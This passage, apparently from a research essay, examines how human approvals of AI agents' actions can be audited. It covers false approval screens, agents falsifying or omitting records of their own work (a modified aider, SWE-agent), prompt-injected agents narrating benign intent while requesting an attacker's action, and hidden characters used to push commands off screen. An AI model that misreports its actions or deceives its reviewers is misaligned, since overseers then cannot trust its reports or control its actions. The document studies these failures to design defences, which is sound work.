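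That fix protects only integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that publishes its digests on a blockchain, but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *AuditWeave* (2026) assumes that its users record events honestly. Signing individual receipts has the same limit, and *CATP* (2026) acknowledges that its signed receipts can't independently prove that the computer that made them was honest.

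In the design of *HANSARD* (2026), witnesses outside the agents number everything that passes through each channel, so a dropped entry leaves a visible gap. This works only on channels that the witnesses observe. They cover calls to models and tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation, but not the reviewer's display.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the hash-chain defence by modifying aider, a coding assistant, to keep false records of its own work. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. Aider hash-chained its records, and the chain verified in all 28 runs. A separate process logged the traffic between aider and the model in a second ledger, which exposed the false records in all 28.

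Records can be incomplete without anyone trying to deceive. Another coding agent in the study, SWE-agent, ran unmodified, and its records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

A second ledger seems the right kind of remedy, but its usefulness depends on where it records. In a further experiment, a program changed failed software test results to passes before they reached either the model or the record. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record. A separate log of the computer's processes had the true result and revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For a false approval screen, the corresponding place to record is the display itself. An extra log at the signing service or the bank would accurately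 record the $82,000, but not the $1.00 shown on the screen.

### Would more signatures help?

Suppose the wire needs approval from two managers. The records will still contain the same two signatures whether both screens showed the true amount, $82,000, or a false one, $1.00.

A companion to Schrock's drafts, posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a policy require approvals from several different people, not just several signatures. This stops one person from approving twice with two keys, but it doesn't prevent several approvers from reading the same false page, as three did at Bybit.

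Separate displays would make it less likely that the managers were shown false details, but the records would still be consistent with either case. The benefit also depends on whether the second manager reads the screen. If that screen is accurate, the manager can stop the wire by noticing that $82,000 is wrong and refusing to sign. If the manager approves without reading, the second signature is still valid but adds no protection.

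## Do reviewers notice the mismatch themselves?

The manager in the wire example sees the false screen before any money moves, so they could in principle catch the mismatch in time. That depends on what else they can see.

Reviewers can notice a mismatch only if they can see what the system will actually do. Suppose a manager expects a one-dollar invoice and the screen reads "approve invoice, $1.00", but approving it sends a wire transfer of $82,000. If the $82,000 doesn't appear anywhere the manager can look, even a careful manager will miss the mismatch. If the manager's phone also shows "wire $82,000 to account X", the manager can discover it, but only by reading the phone and comparing it with the screen, so the outcome depends on whether reviewers do this.

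### When the reviewer has only the false description

Kodathala and colleagues used language models in place of human reviewers. Some agent products already send approval requests to a model instead of a person, so the results also apply directly to those products.

In one test request, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent does this, but also blind-copies an address that an attacker controls. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's narrated summary, which included the file, the boss's address and the subject line, all accurate and consistent with the user's request. The same models all refused when they saw a card that the approval gateway had computed from the action. The card had both recipients in its title, the number of recipients in a risk note, and the agent's own text in a box labelled untrusted.

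The full test had 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked suspicious. Models from nine vendors each judged every request four times in each format. They refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the narrated summary and 98% when they read the card. The display mattered more than the model, since the lowest refusal rate for any model with the card was 90% and the highest with the summary was 52%.

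Even the 0.30 reflects little vigilance by the models. They caught nothing when the summary left out the harmful detail, as with the blind copy. They refused 0.96 of the requests that involved a lookalike web address, because the agent's summary happened to repeat the address. The set also included a harmful and a harmless request with identical summaries, so nobody could tell the two apart by reading them.

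The models refused none of the harmless requests when they read the summaries, but refused 16% of them when they read the cards. Most of these false refusals came from how the researchers built the test. To avoid real content, they filled message bodies with placeholder text, which only the card displayed, and 88 of the 103 false refusals cited it. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders don't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal of a harmful card that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss. But a card that shows more gives the approver more to object to, and real emails contain odd-looking text too.

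### Simulated reviewers, and what the agent's explanation does

Kodathala and colleagues also tested simulated reviewers, small programs that read in fixed ways, on 609 task-and-attack pairs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted instructions to try to divert an agent from its user's task. The agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted while requesting the attacker's action.

With a narrated summary, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the card and a simulated reviewer that always compared it with the task, 3% succeeded. The attacks that still succeeded were all actions the policy allowed without requiring approval.

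Another simulated reviewer accepted the agent's text whenever it was on the screen. With this reviewer, 54% of the attacks succeeded with or without the card, because the card still showed the agent's explanation in its untrusted box. When the researchers removed the box, the figure fell to 5%. The explanation had less effect on the language models. Removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any of them.

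It isn't clear whether people behave more like the gullible program or like the models. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of people supervising a web-browsing agent, offers a small hint. While one participant was ordering food, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, although the browser, which was also on display, showed only two. This is only one person, but trusting the agent's account over visible evidence is the behaviour that makes an explanation box dangerous. For irreversible actions, it seems safer to hide the explanation until the reviewer asks for it.

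A display can also be truthful but incomplete. Payment confirmations traditionally show only the payee and the amount. Kodathala and colleagues tested this format on a simulated reviewer that overlooks some differences at assumed rates. The reviewer approved 20% of the attacks with the short display and 6% with the full card. The agent described its actions honestly, so the gap came from what the short display omitted, such as an email's body or its extra recipient. The full card might help real people less. Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 cryptocurrency wallet users in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, and 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few look at the other fields.

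Kodathala and colleagues used no human approvers in their experiments and make no claim about how often people catch such attacks. Their results show how much an approver could catch from a given display.

### Bank customers and voters with a truthful second view

Banks faced this problem long before AI agents. To confirm an online transfer, a bank often texts the customer a one-time code and the transfer details it received. The customer is supposed to check the details before typing the code into the web page. If malware on the computer has changed the destination account, the text shows the changed number, so the customer has an accurate record of the transfer on a separate device.

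*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied this method, and *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) summarises the results. When half the digits of the account number were wrong, 21% of users failed to notice. When one digit in eight was wrong, 61% of the altered transfers went through. Banks normally hold the customer responsible for a transfer that carries a valid code, which Alzomai and colleagues argue is unreasonable if a significant share of customers can't use the method correctly.

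The same weakness appears in formal proofs. *FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) describes a protocol that adds a second display to protect web transactions, but notes that an attacker who controls the first device can still succeed if the user doesn't compare the details on the second.

Elections provide better evidence, because researchers have run larger experiments there. A voter using a ballot-marking device chooses candidates on a touch screen, and the machine prints a paper ballot that the voter can read before scanning it. If the machine prints the wrong name, recounting the paper repeats the error. Only the voter can therefore catch it, just as only the reviewer can catch a false approval screen.

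*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 241 people in mock polling places at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The researchers modified real voting machines to misprint one race on every ballot. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds and who complained.

| What the poll workers did | Voters | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
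|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| Put up a sign asking voters to check | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Before voting, reminded voters to check | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| After printing, told voters that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| After printing, asked whether voters had reviewed each selection | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| Official-record reminder, plus a written list of candidates to vote for | 13 | 100.0% | 38.5% |
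| Review question, plus the written list | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

The official-record reminder made nearly everyone look at the printed ballot, but only 16% reported the error. Most of these voters had to compare 13 printed races with their memory of what they had chosen. In the group that did best, 85.7% reported the error. Those voters had a written list to check against, and a poll worker asked whether they had checked. The figure is rough because the group had only 21 people, but the difference from the other groups is too large to ignore.

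*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) measured how many voters examined their printout and how many of those found a change. All 108 participants voted from a list. Only 25 examined the printout, and 19 of those found a change, so the overall detection rate was 17.6%. Reminders raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. In a later experiment, reported in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022), participants were required to compare the printout with their list, and they made 4 errors in 1,440 contests.

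People are therefore very good at this comparison when they have a reference and someone makes them do it, but they mostly don't do it on their own. In *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, Appel cites observations from a real polling place where half the voters never inspected the printout. The other half looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds, on a ballot with 18 contests.

Reviewers of agents' proposals are probably less able than voters to notice a mismatch. A voter chose the candidates a few minutes earlier, and a bank customer usually has the account number at hand. A manager who releases a payment that software prepared may never have known the right account number. The manager's equivalent of the written list is the supplier's invoice, which helps only if it comes from somewhere other than the system that prepared the payment.

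The ballot experiment also gives some support to Schrock's suggestion to track how long reviewers take. Voters who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing and scanning, compared with 43 seconds for the rest. They may have spent some of the extra time talking to a poll worker, so a long pause doesn't prove careful reading, though a very short one is better evidence that the reviewer didn't read.

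### People reviewing agents' requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the approval of agents' actions. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has built from raw invoice rows. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has little reason to refuse.

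Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four displays, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's restriction.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0: short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| C1: adds the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| C2: adds the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
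| C3: same facts as C2, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The exact details in C1 are roughly what software can compute from the action alone. They helped, but reviewers still approved 43.3% of the harmful requests. The further improvement in C2 came from telling reviewers what the user had forbidden and where the file came from, which can't be computed from the action. Even a display that describes the signed action perfectly can leave out information the reviewer needs to judge it.

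The advantage of C3 over C2 is uncertain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals with C3 (95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 under each display. Better arrangement can also make reviewers more confident that the agent was right when they miss an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed this when they tested a redesigned interface on 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate.

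Even with C3, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, in a test where every second request was harmful. Employees who see one harmful request a year would probably do worse.

In another experiment (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Every prompt described the action truthfully and in plain language. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the prompts for actions outside the task.

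That figure overstates inattention, because some people may have read the prompt and liked the idea. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without the airport call, the approval rate is about 32%. Liking the idea is a less plausible explanation for the 12 people who let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, or the 12 who let it read private messages.

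Wallet users also struggle with displays that contain the right data in a form they can't interpret. Qin and Duan showed 30 people, most of them experienced, eight simulated signing screens and asked which requests they would sign. Forty percent said they would sign the phishing request, close to the 43.3% for a regular spending approval and the 46.7% for a login to a well-known marketplace. In a separate experiment with 128 people, those who saw a plain-language explanation of the decoded request identified risky signatures more accurately than those who used a standard wallet screen. This supports the kind of clear signing the wallet industry adopted after Bybit, at least for people who read what the wallet shows.

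### Approval fatigue

Most approval prompts concern harmless actions, and people come to expect that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users of its coding agent, Claude Code, click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to refuse when a request gets their attention.

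Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that the company was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own files, so they had less to lose than a real user. But the stakes stayed the same throughout a session, so they don't explain the decline during it. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the decline. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on a reviewer to catch a rare false display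 late in the day.

Many users give up on reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script does.

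The evidence that sending fewer prompts reduces over-approval is mixed. Yan let one group set rules in advance for kinds of action such as spending or deleting, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions outside the task, against 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison isn't clean, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. Still, the result suggests that fatigue isn't the only reason people approve too much.

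Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who becomes more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about every action, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks in the last case used actions that the system allowed without asking. The ranking changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the figures suggest which factors matter but are not a forecast. In a separate simulation, a compromised agent that kept sending requests always won approval eventually if the system didn't limit the number of requests, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time if it did.

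Warnings may help if they force a pause. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people on deception by compromised agents in *Are You Sure?* and conclude that effective warnings interrupt the work and take little effort to check. That fits the ballot experiment, where 11 of the 30 voters in the group with the sign never noticed it, while a poll worker's question at the right moment, together with a list, worked well.

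### If nobody complained

In a dispute, an operator may argue that the reviewer would have noticed and reported a false screen. The voting figures can be used to estimate roughly how strong that argument is.

Let d be the probability that a reviewer notices a false screen and reports it, and suppose that nobody reports an accurate one. Silence then multiplies the odds that the screen was false by 1 − d. At the unaided voters' rate of 6.6%, the odds fall by only about 7%. At the 85.7% rate for voters who had a list and were prompted to use it, they fall to about a seventh. If the reviewer had only a convincing false description, d is close to zero and silence is almost no evidence that the screen was accurate. The operator therefore has to show that the reviewer had a truthful second view, and preferably that the system made the reviewer compare the screen with it.

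Complaints are more likely to reveal repeated deception than a single instance. If n reviewers each see a false screen, and each independently has a chance d of noticing and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. With d at 6.6%, ten false screens produce a complaint about half the time, and it takes 44 to reach 95%. An attacker who needs hundreds of small payments is therefore likely to encounter someone who complains, whereas the Bybit attackers had to deceive only three people one time.

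Someone also has to recognise that a complaint may point to a wrong display. Of the 44 voters who wrote in the exit survey that their ballot had changed, five thought the mistake might have been their own. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that election officials track how often voters report errors. Approval systems could do the same, but they would need a separate way to report a wrong display, because pressing "refuse" doesn't show whether the reviewer disliked the payment or didn't recognise it.

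## How can an auditor re-derive the rendering from the signed data?

When nobody complained at the time, an auditor has to work from the records. A signed receipt contains the whole action. If software used a fixed rule to produce the reviewer's text from that action, the auditor can re-derive the text. This means applying the rule again to find what the text should have been, then comparing the result with the text that the approval software submitted as what it showed the reviewer.

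### A renderer that reads only the action

Schrock bases the check on a deterministic renderer, a pure function whose output depends only on the canonical action. It must not use the clock, the computer's language settings, files, the network or random numbers. Equal actions must produce the same bytes on any computer, in any country and at any time.

The renderer reads a closed list of fields in a fixed order and gives each one a fixed label. Schrock's examples are the action type, target, organization, initiator, policy, amount, currency, time of the request and risk signals. The renderer outputs the labelled lines, the same lines joined into one text, and a rendering digest, which is a fingerprint of the lines in canonical form.

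These restrictions make the display less convenient, because the renderer can't write "requested five minutes ago" or look up a supplier's name in an address book. A warning such as "first payment to this account" depends on the payment history, so the system would have to write it into the action before the reviewer signs. That may be why risk signals are on Schrock's list.

An older design for hardware wallets, *ADR 050* (2021), was less strict. It was part of Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for building blockchains, and it let the renderer read the blockchain's current state, for example to find out how to display a coin or which language the user preferred. The wallet signed the resulting text, and the network rendered the transaction again before accepting it. If the state had changed, the two texts could differ, and the network would reject the transaction. An auditor who repeated the rendering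 years later would first have to reconstruct the old state. Cosmos SDK removed the feature in version 0.55.

### The audit in five steps

The rest of the argument needs some notation:

- a is the canonical action in the receipt.
- h(a) is its digest, SHA-256(JCS(a)).
- R is the renderer, and R(a) is the text it produces from a.
- r is the claimed rendering, the text that the approval software submitted as the one it showed.
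- m is the text that was really on the screen.

The auditor can obtain all of these except m. The audit then runs:

1. Check the reviewer's signature on the context, as for any receipt.
2. Match the action to the digest. Compute h(a) and compare it with the action digest inside the signed context.
3. Run the pinned version of R on a. Pinned means that the auditor knows, independently of whoever presents the receipt, exactly which version applied when the reviewer signed.
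4. Compare R(a) with r, byte for byte. If the record contains only a digest of r, compare digests.
5. Report the signature and the presentation as separate results.

The renderer's version matters for two reasons. If a later release changed the label "amount" to "total", honest old renderings would no longer match. Worse, an operator could supply its own renderer with the receipt, and that renderer could deterministically display an $82,000 wire as a one-dollar invoice. For high-value approvals, Schrock's companion draft on receipts requires the operator to register the display templates with the approval policy. The signed context contains the policy's digest, so the reviewer's signature also covers the display rules, and nobody can replace them later without detection.

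Schrock requires separate results because each check can succeed when the other fails. For example, a matching text must not count as permission to act. The companion draft also distinguishes three ways the presentation check can fail: evidence the policy requires is missing, the evidence doesn't match the action, or it comes from a source the relying party has no independent reason to trust. An operator that kept no rendering therefore gets a different result from one whose rendering was wrong.

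### Checking the $1.00 rendering

Schrock's text leaves the exact labels and layout to the implementation. For a worked example, it is easier to use the rule in Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, another Internet-Draft, which describes a token that a person's device signs when the person approves an action. The rule is short enough to apply by hand. The action type goes on the first line. The parameters follow in alphabetical order, one per line, each written as its name, a colon, a space and its value. The renderer doubles any backslash and writes any line break inside a value as the two characters `\n`. For the wire, this gives:

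```
a    = {"action_type":"wire.release","parameters":{"amount":"82000.00","beneficiary":"account X","currency":"USD"}}

R(a) = wire.release
       amount: 82000.00
       beneficiary: account X
       currency: USD
```

Suppose that the approval page took its text from a separate description and recorded what it displayed, so r is "approve invoice, $1.00". The five steps give:

1. The signature verifies, because the manager's phone signed this context and nobody has changed it.
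2. h(a) equals the digest in the context, so a is the action that the phone signed.
3. R(a) is the four lines above.
4. R(a) ≠ r.
5. Signature: valid. Presentation: mismatch.

The auditor now knows that the manager's key signed an $82,000 wire and that the text the page recorded doesn't describe that wire. The receipt alone could establish only the first fact.

If the record contains only a digest of r, the auditor learns that r was not R(a), but not what it was. To find out more, the auditor can run R on the other actions that were awaiting approval at the time and compare the digests of the results with the recorded one. If one matches, the page probably displayed the correct rendering of a different pending action. This could be a bug, or it could be the swap that Kodathala and colleagues found with Tamarin when they dropped their assumption of an honest page. If the page displayed a narrated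 summary, its digest would probably match none of them.

In Thallapelly's design, the party about to execute the action does the check before acting, so it can prevent a loss that a later audit could only explain. One test case is a payment of 100.00 to acct_9 with the correct action digest but the digest of some other text. A system that checked only the action would make the payment, while one that also checks the text refuses it. Thallapelly requires the executing party to recompute both digests from its own data about what it is about to do, because comparing a token with values from the same token would only show that the token is internally consistent.

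### A false screen that passes the check

Now suppose an attacker controls the approval page and knows about the check. The screen again reads "approve invoice, $1.00", but the page runs R on the real action and submits the result as r. This takes almost no effort. R has to be available to auditors, so it is available to attackers too, and Schrock has published an open-source implementation.

| | Honest page | Page that records its false text | Page that submits the correct text |
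|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen (m) | R(a) | "approve invoice, $1.00" | "approve invoice, $1.00" |
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| h(a) against the signed context | Match | Match | Match |
| Submitted text (r) | R(a) | "approve invoice, $1.00" | R(a) |
| R(a) against r | Match | Mismatch | Match |

The auditor can't see the row for m. Without it, the honest page and the page that submits the correct text look identical to the auditor. Anyone who holds a can compute R(a), so producing R(a) is no evidence of what was on the screen.

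A mismatch is strong evidence of a fault somewhere, but the strength of the evidence from a match depends on what could have made the screen false. Let p be the probability that a false screen comes with a correct r, and suppose that a true screen always produces a match. A match then multiplies the odds that the screen was false by p. If the auditor is worried about a bug in a page that accurately records whatever it displays, p is close to zero and a match almost rules the bug out. For an attacker who has read the specification, p is close to one, so a match barely changes the odds.

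Bybit's case falls somewhere between these. If Safe's page had recorded the text it displayed, and the attackers had left the recording code alone, r would have described an ordinary transfer, while R would have produced a description of the takeover from the signed data. Comparing the two before execution could have stopped the theft. But the attackers controlled the whole page and had tailored their code to it, so they would probably have changed the recorded text as well.

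An operator could also keep no rendering and compute R(a) the day before the audit, so the auditor needs evidence that r existed when the reviewer signed. Schrock's receipt format has an optional field for this, which holds a digest of the displayed text inside the signed context. After the reviewer signs, nobody can substitute another text without breaking the signature. Thallapelly makes the equivalent field compulsory, which seems better, since an operator with something to hide will leave out an optional one. The field shows that the text existed at signing, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer saw it, because the attacker's page can supply the digest of R(a) while displaying something else.

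### Different actions need different texts

An honest screen is only as informative as the renderer behind it. Determinism means that equal actions give equal texts:

a₁ = a₂ ⇒ R(a₁) = R(a₂)

A program that prints "Please approve" for every action satisfies this condition. To know what they are approving, reviewers need the converse:

R(a₁) = R(a₂) ⇒ a₁ = a₂

If several actions can produce the same text, a match doesn't show that the reviewer saw which one they were approving. Schrock doesn't state the condition that different actions must produce different text, but Kodathala and colleagues do, and they test their gateway for it. Cosmos SDK went further and required a parser that could recover the original transaction from the text, except that the renderer could replace long values, such as byte strings of more than 32 bytes, with a digest.

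The condition is easy to break by accident. OASNT's human-readable text can be ambiguous, although Thallapelly argues that the escaping rules make both the human-readable and machine-readable encodings unambiguous. A parameter called `memo` with the value `refund: approved` gives the line "memo: refund: approved", and so does a parameter called `memo: refund` with the value `approved`. The damage is limited because the token also carries a digest of the action, which would differ, but the reviewer couldn't tell the two apart. A closed list of field names, like Schrock's, removes this ambiguity because nobody can invent a name with a colon in it.

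A renderer can also satisfy the condition uselessly by printing the digest h(a) at the bottom. Both the card of Kodathala and colleagues and the Cosmos text include such a digest. No two renderings are then identical, but a reviewer can't read the digest, so the readable lines also have to differ whenever the consequences differ.

Values need visible types for the same reason. In structured data, `true` can be a yes-or-no value or text, and a program may act differently on each. Kodathala and colleagues put quotation marks around text and print the type beside each argument. Their gateway also allows at most one amount per request. Otherwise an agent could send an `amount` of 10000 and a `total` of −10000, which would pass a check on their sum because they add up to zero.

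### How an omitted field gets past the audit

Schrock's example list of fields includes the amount and currency but not the payee. The sample action in the companion draft is a $2.4 million wire transfer whose target is a record number in a treasury system. The beneficiary is among the parameters, so a renderer that followed the list literally would not show who receives the money.

Suppose that a₁ is an $82,000 wire to a supplier and a₂ is the same wire to account X, which belongs to an attacker. If R omits the beneficiary, the texts are the same:

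```
R(a₁) = R(a₂) = wire.release
                amount: 82000.00
                currency: USD
```

A compromised agent proposes a₂. The manager expects to pay the supplier $82,000, and the page correctly displays R(a₂), which looks right. The manager approves, and the money goes to the attacker. In the audit, the signature verifies, h(a₂) matches the signed context, and R(a₂) equals r, so both results are clean. Everything on the screen was true, and no reader could have found the problem there.

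The list is only an example, and a real deployment would presumably add the payee. But before relying on a match, an auditor should check whether changing each field of a would change what happens. If it would, the field has to appear. Kodathala and colleagues found a related fault in the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments by AI agents. The protocol's sample card displays the merchant's name, while the payment rules identify the merchant by an ID, so two merchants with the same name would look the same to the user.

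For privacy, the sample wire also contains the beneficiary's account number only as a hash. The bank can recompute the hash, but a renderer that reads only the action can't turn it back into an account number, so even if R printed the field, the manager would see a meaningless string. The system would have to put some readable digits into the action or show the account by another route. Above a threshold that each organisation sets, Schrock does require a second display of the amount and the beneficiary, on a surface that the operator of the approval system didn't write. For example, the bank could send these details to the manager's phone.

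A field that R doesn't recognise should lead to a refusal, because an agent could otherwise hide a consequential detail in a field that nobody had thought to display. The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues rejects any request with an argument that isn't in the tool's declared format. Schrock warns against renderers that guess at unfamiliar fields or silently shorten values.

### Text that outsiders write

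Some fields contain text from the agent or from strangers, such as a memo or a supplier's name. Suppose that someone puts a line break into the memo of the $82,000 wire, followed by the words "corrected amount: 1.00". A careless renderer would display:

```
wire.release
amount: 82000.00
beneficiary: account X
currency: USD
memo: refund
corrected amount: 1.00
```

The last line looks like a field, but it is part of the memo. Thallapelly's rule keeps the memo on one line:

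```
memo: refund\ncorrected amount: 1.00
```

The rule changes only backslashes and line breaks, so text can still be disguised with Unicode control characters that reverse its direction, letters from different alphabets that look alike, and blank characters. In one example from Kodathala and colleagues, an agent placed 3,000 blank Braille characters before a command to download and run a script, to push the command off the phone's screen. Their card replaces the blanks with a marker showing how many there were, and adds a warning about the command. The Model Context Protocol form prompt they tested had no such defence, and passed on a message with 400 blank characters and a direction-reversing control exactly as the server had written it.

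Schrock requires the renderer to neutralize such characters by a specified, deterministic transformation, so that the auditor's copy of R treats them the same way. Deleting them would be easiest, but it can violate the condition from two sections earlier, because two names that differ only by a hidden character would then produce the same text. Replacing each one with a visible marker is safer, provided that an outsider can't get the same result by typing the marker as ordinary text.

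Labels also need protection, because an agent that may name its own arguments can call one "Verified by client". Kodathala and colleagues print agent-chosen names only in a separate section with the prefix `arg.`, and never use them as headings. Schrock's receipts let the agent add a reason of up to 280 characters. Approval software must show this reason as plain text, separate from the action and labeled as the agent's unverified claim. The reason is in the signed context but outside a, so R(a) doesn't contain it. An auditor can read it in the context, but comparing R(a) with r doesn't show whether the software displayed it properly.

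Where R can't show a value safely, Schrock requires it to refuse. This delays the payment, which is better than risking the money on a misleading text. But refusals also cause problems that the draft doesn't discuss. A renderer that rejects every mixture of alphabets will reject some genuine supplier names, and an operator who sees this every week will look for a way around the renderer. An outsider could also deliberately block a payment by putting a character that R rejects in an invoice. The rules for R therefore need testing on ordinary business data as well as on attacks.

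A value can go out of date even if neutralization is perfect. Thallapelly gives the example of an account balance or exchange rate that a system puts into the action. The reviewer sees the value, it is signed with the key, and the rendering matches, but the real figure may have changed by the time the action runs. The executing system has to recheck such values itself.

### What the display attestation adds

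So far, r could be an unsigned line in the operator's database. A display attestation ties it to the approving software, which signs a statement containing h(a) and the rendering digest with its own key, separate from the reviewer's. The operator stores this statement next to the receipt, so older verifiers can ignore it. A bank or other relying party may refuse high-stakes actions that arrive without a valid attestation.

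To check the attestation, the auditor verifies the signature, confirms that h(a) is the digest of the signed action, and compares the rendering digest with the digest of R(a). If the operator supplies the verification key together with the attestation, anyone could have created both. In the companion draft, Schrock therefore accepts only a key that the relying party has pinned beforehand.

A valid attestation proves that the holder of that key signed the statement. To infer what the manager saw, the auditor must also trust that only the approving software can use the key, that this software displays the text it attests, and that nothing hides or changes the text before the manager sees it. Another program could, for example, place a window over the text or alter the display driver. Android Protected Confirmation and similar hardware features address this kind of interference.

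The value of an attestation as evidence depends largely on who wrote the software. If the operator wrote the approval page and controls its key, the attestation is only the operator's own signed claim, much like a receipt signed with an operator-held key. An attestation from a separate company's wallet or phone app is better evidence, since to falsify it the operator would also have to corrupt that company or its software. For high-value policies, Schrock requires that someone other than the operator write the display software.

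The attestation might be most useful after a fraud is discovered. Suppose investigators recover a page's code from a browser cache, as they did at Bybit, and find that it displayed $1.00. If the page had signed an attestation for the $82,000 text, they would have a false statement signed with a known key, and the manager would have a much stronger defence. If r were logged without a signature, people could dispute who had written it.

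The renderer covers only text that comes from the action. Some systems instead store a digest of the whole card, including the agent's stated intent, as Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* describes.

### What changed between July and September 2026

In the first version of *Presentation Binding for Human-Authorization Receipts*, Schrock (2026) argued that a surface that displayed "$1" for an $82,000 action couldn't produce a rendering that could be re-derived from the signed data, so anyone could detect the deviation offline without trusting the surface. The second version, dated 11 September, keeps the renderer and the attestation but withdraws this conclusion.

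| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that re-derivation addresses | Most false displays | One pattern of false display |
| What an auditor can detect | That the surface displayed something else | That the submitted rendering doesn't match the signed action |
| Trust in the surface | Not needed for detection | Needed before a match says anything about the screen |
| Effect of the attestation | Raises the cost of an attack | Doesn't by itself make a false display expensive |
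| Attack that remains | Expensive | "can remain cheap and scalable" |

The September version is right. The July argument treated the text on the screen and the text in the record as the same thing, but a dishonest page can display one text and record another. The September version also dropped the July subtitle, "Proving the Human Approved What They Saw".

The companion draft credits Thallapelly with pointing out that nobody can check afterwards whether the software showed a faithful text unless the evidence is tied to that text. Partly in response, Schrock dropped the claim that a basic receipt proves a faithful display and added the optional checks. The same limit applies to Thallapelly's own version, which states that the digest covers the text the device rendered but can't prove that a human read it or that the operating system displayed it faithfully.

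None of this is an agreed standard, and Schrock's document is an individual draft that the IETF hasn't endorsed. Schrock's employer, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., also has a commercial interest in the idea. Its website advertises products, prices and pilot projects, and its *Trust before high-risk action* is a pitch to investors. That interest is a reason to read the July claims with caution, and perhaps to give more weight to the September concessions, because they make the product sound less powerful.

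The software is also new. The draft lists one reference renderer, written in JavaScript. Its tests reject renderings that don't match their actions and include hostile characters as input. The requirement that every computer produce identical bytes will be more convincing once someone else has written a renderer from the specification and obtained the same output. Schrock acknowledges that the JavaScript, Python and Go receipt verifiers share one repository, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

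Re-derivation can still catch many failures that don't involve a determined attacker, such as a page that displays a stale action, a template that drops a digit, or an agent's summary that the page records as displayed. An operator could run the comparison on every approval before execution with very little overhead. If an attacker may control the page, the September draft leaves the relying party to decide how far to trust the software and the display.

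## What must be kept when the screen held more than the signed data?

An auditor can re-derive the text a reviewer saw only if all of it came from the signed action. Many reviewers see more than that. A loan officer sees a case file and a credit score, and an insurer's doctor sees a claim and a coverage policy, but the signed decision may contain little more than a reference number and "approved".

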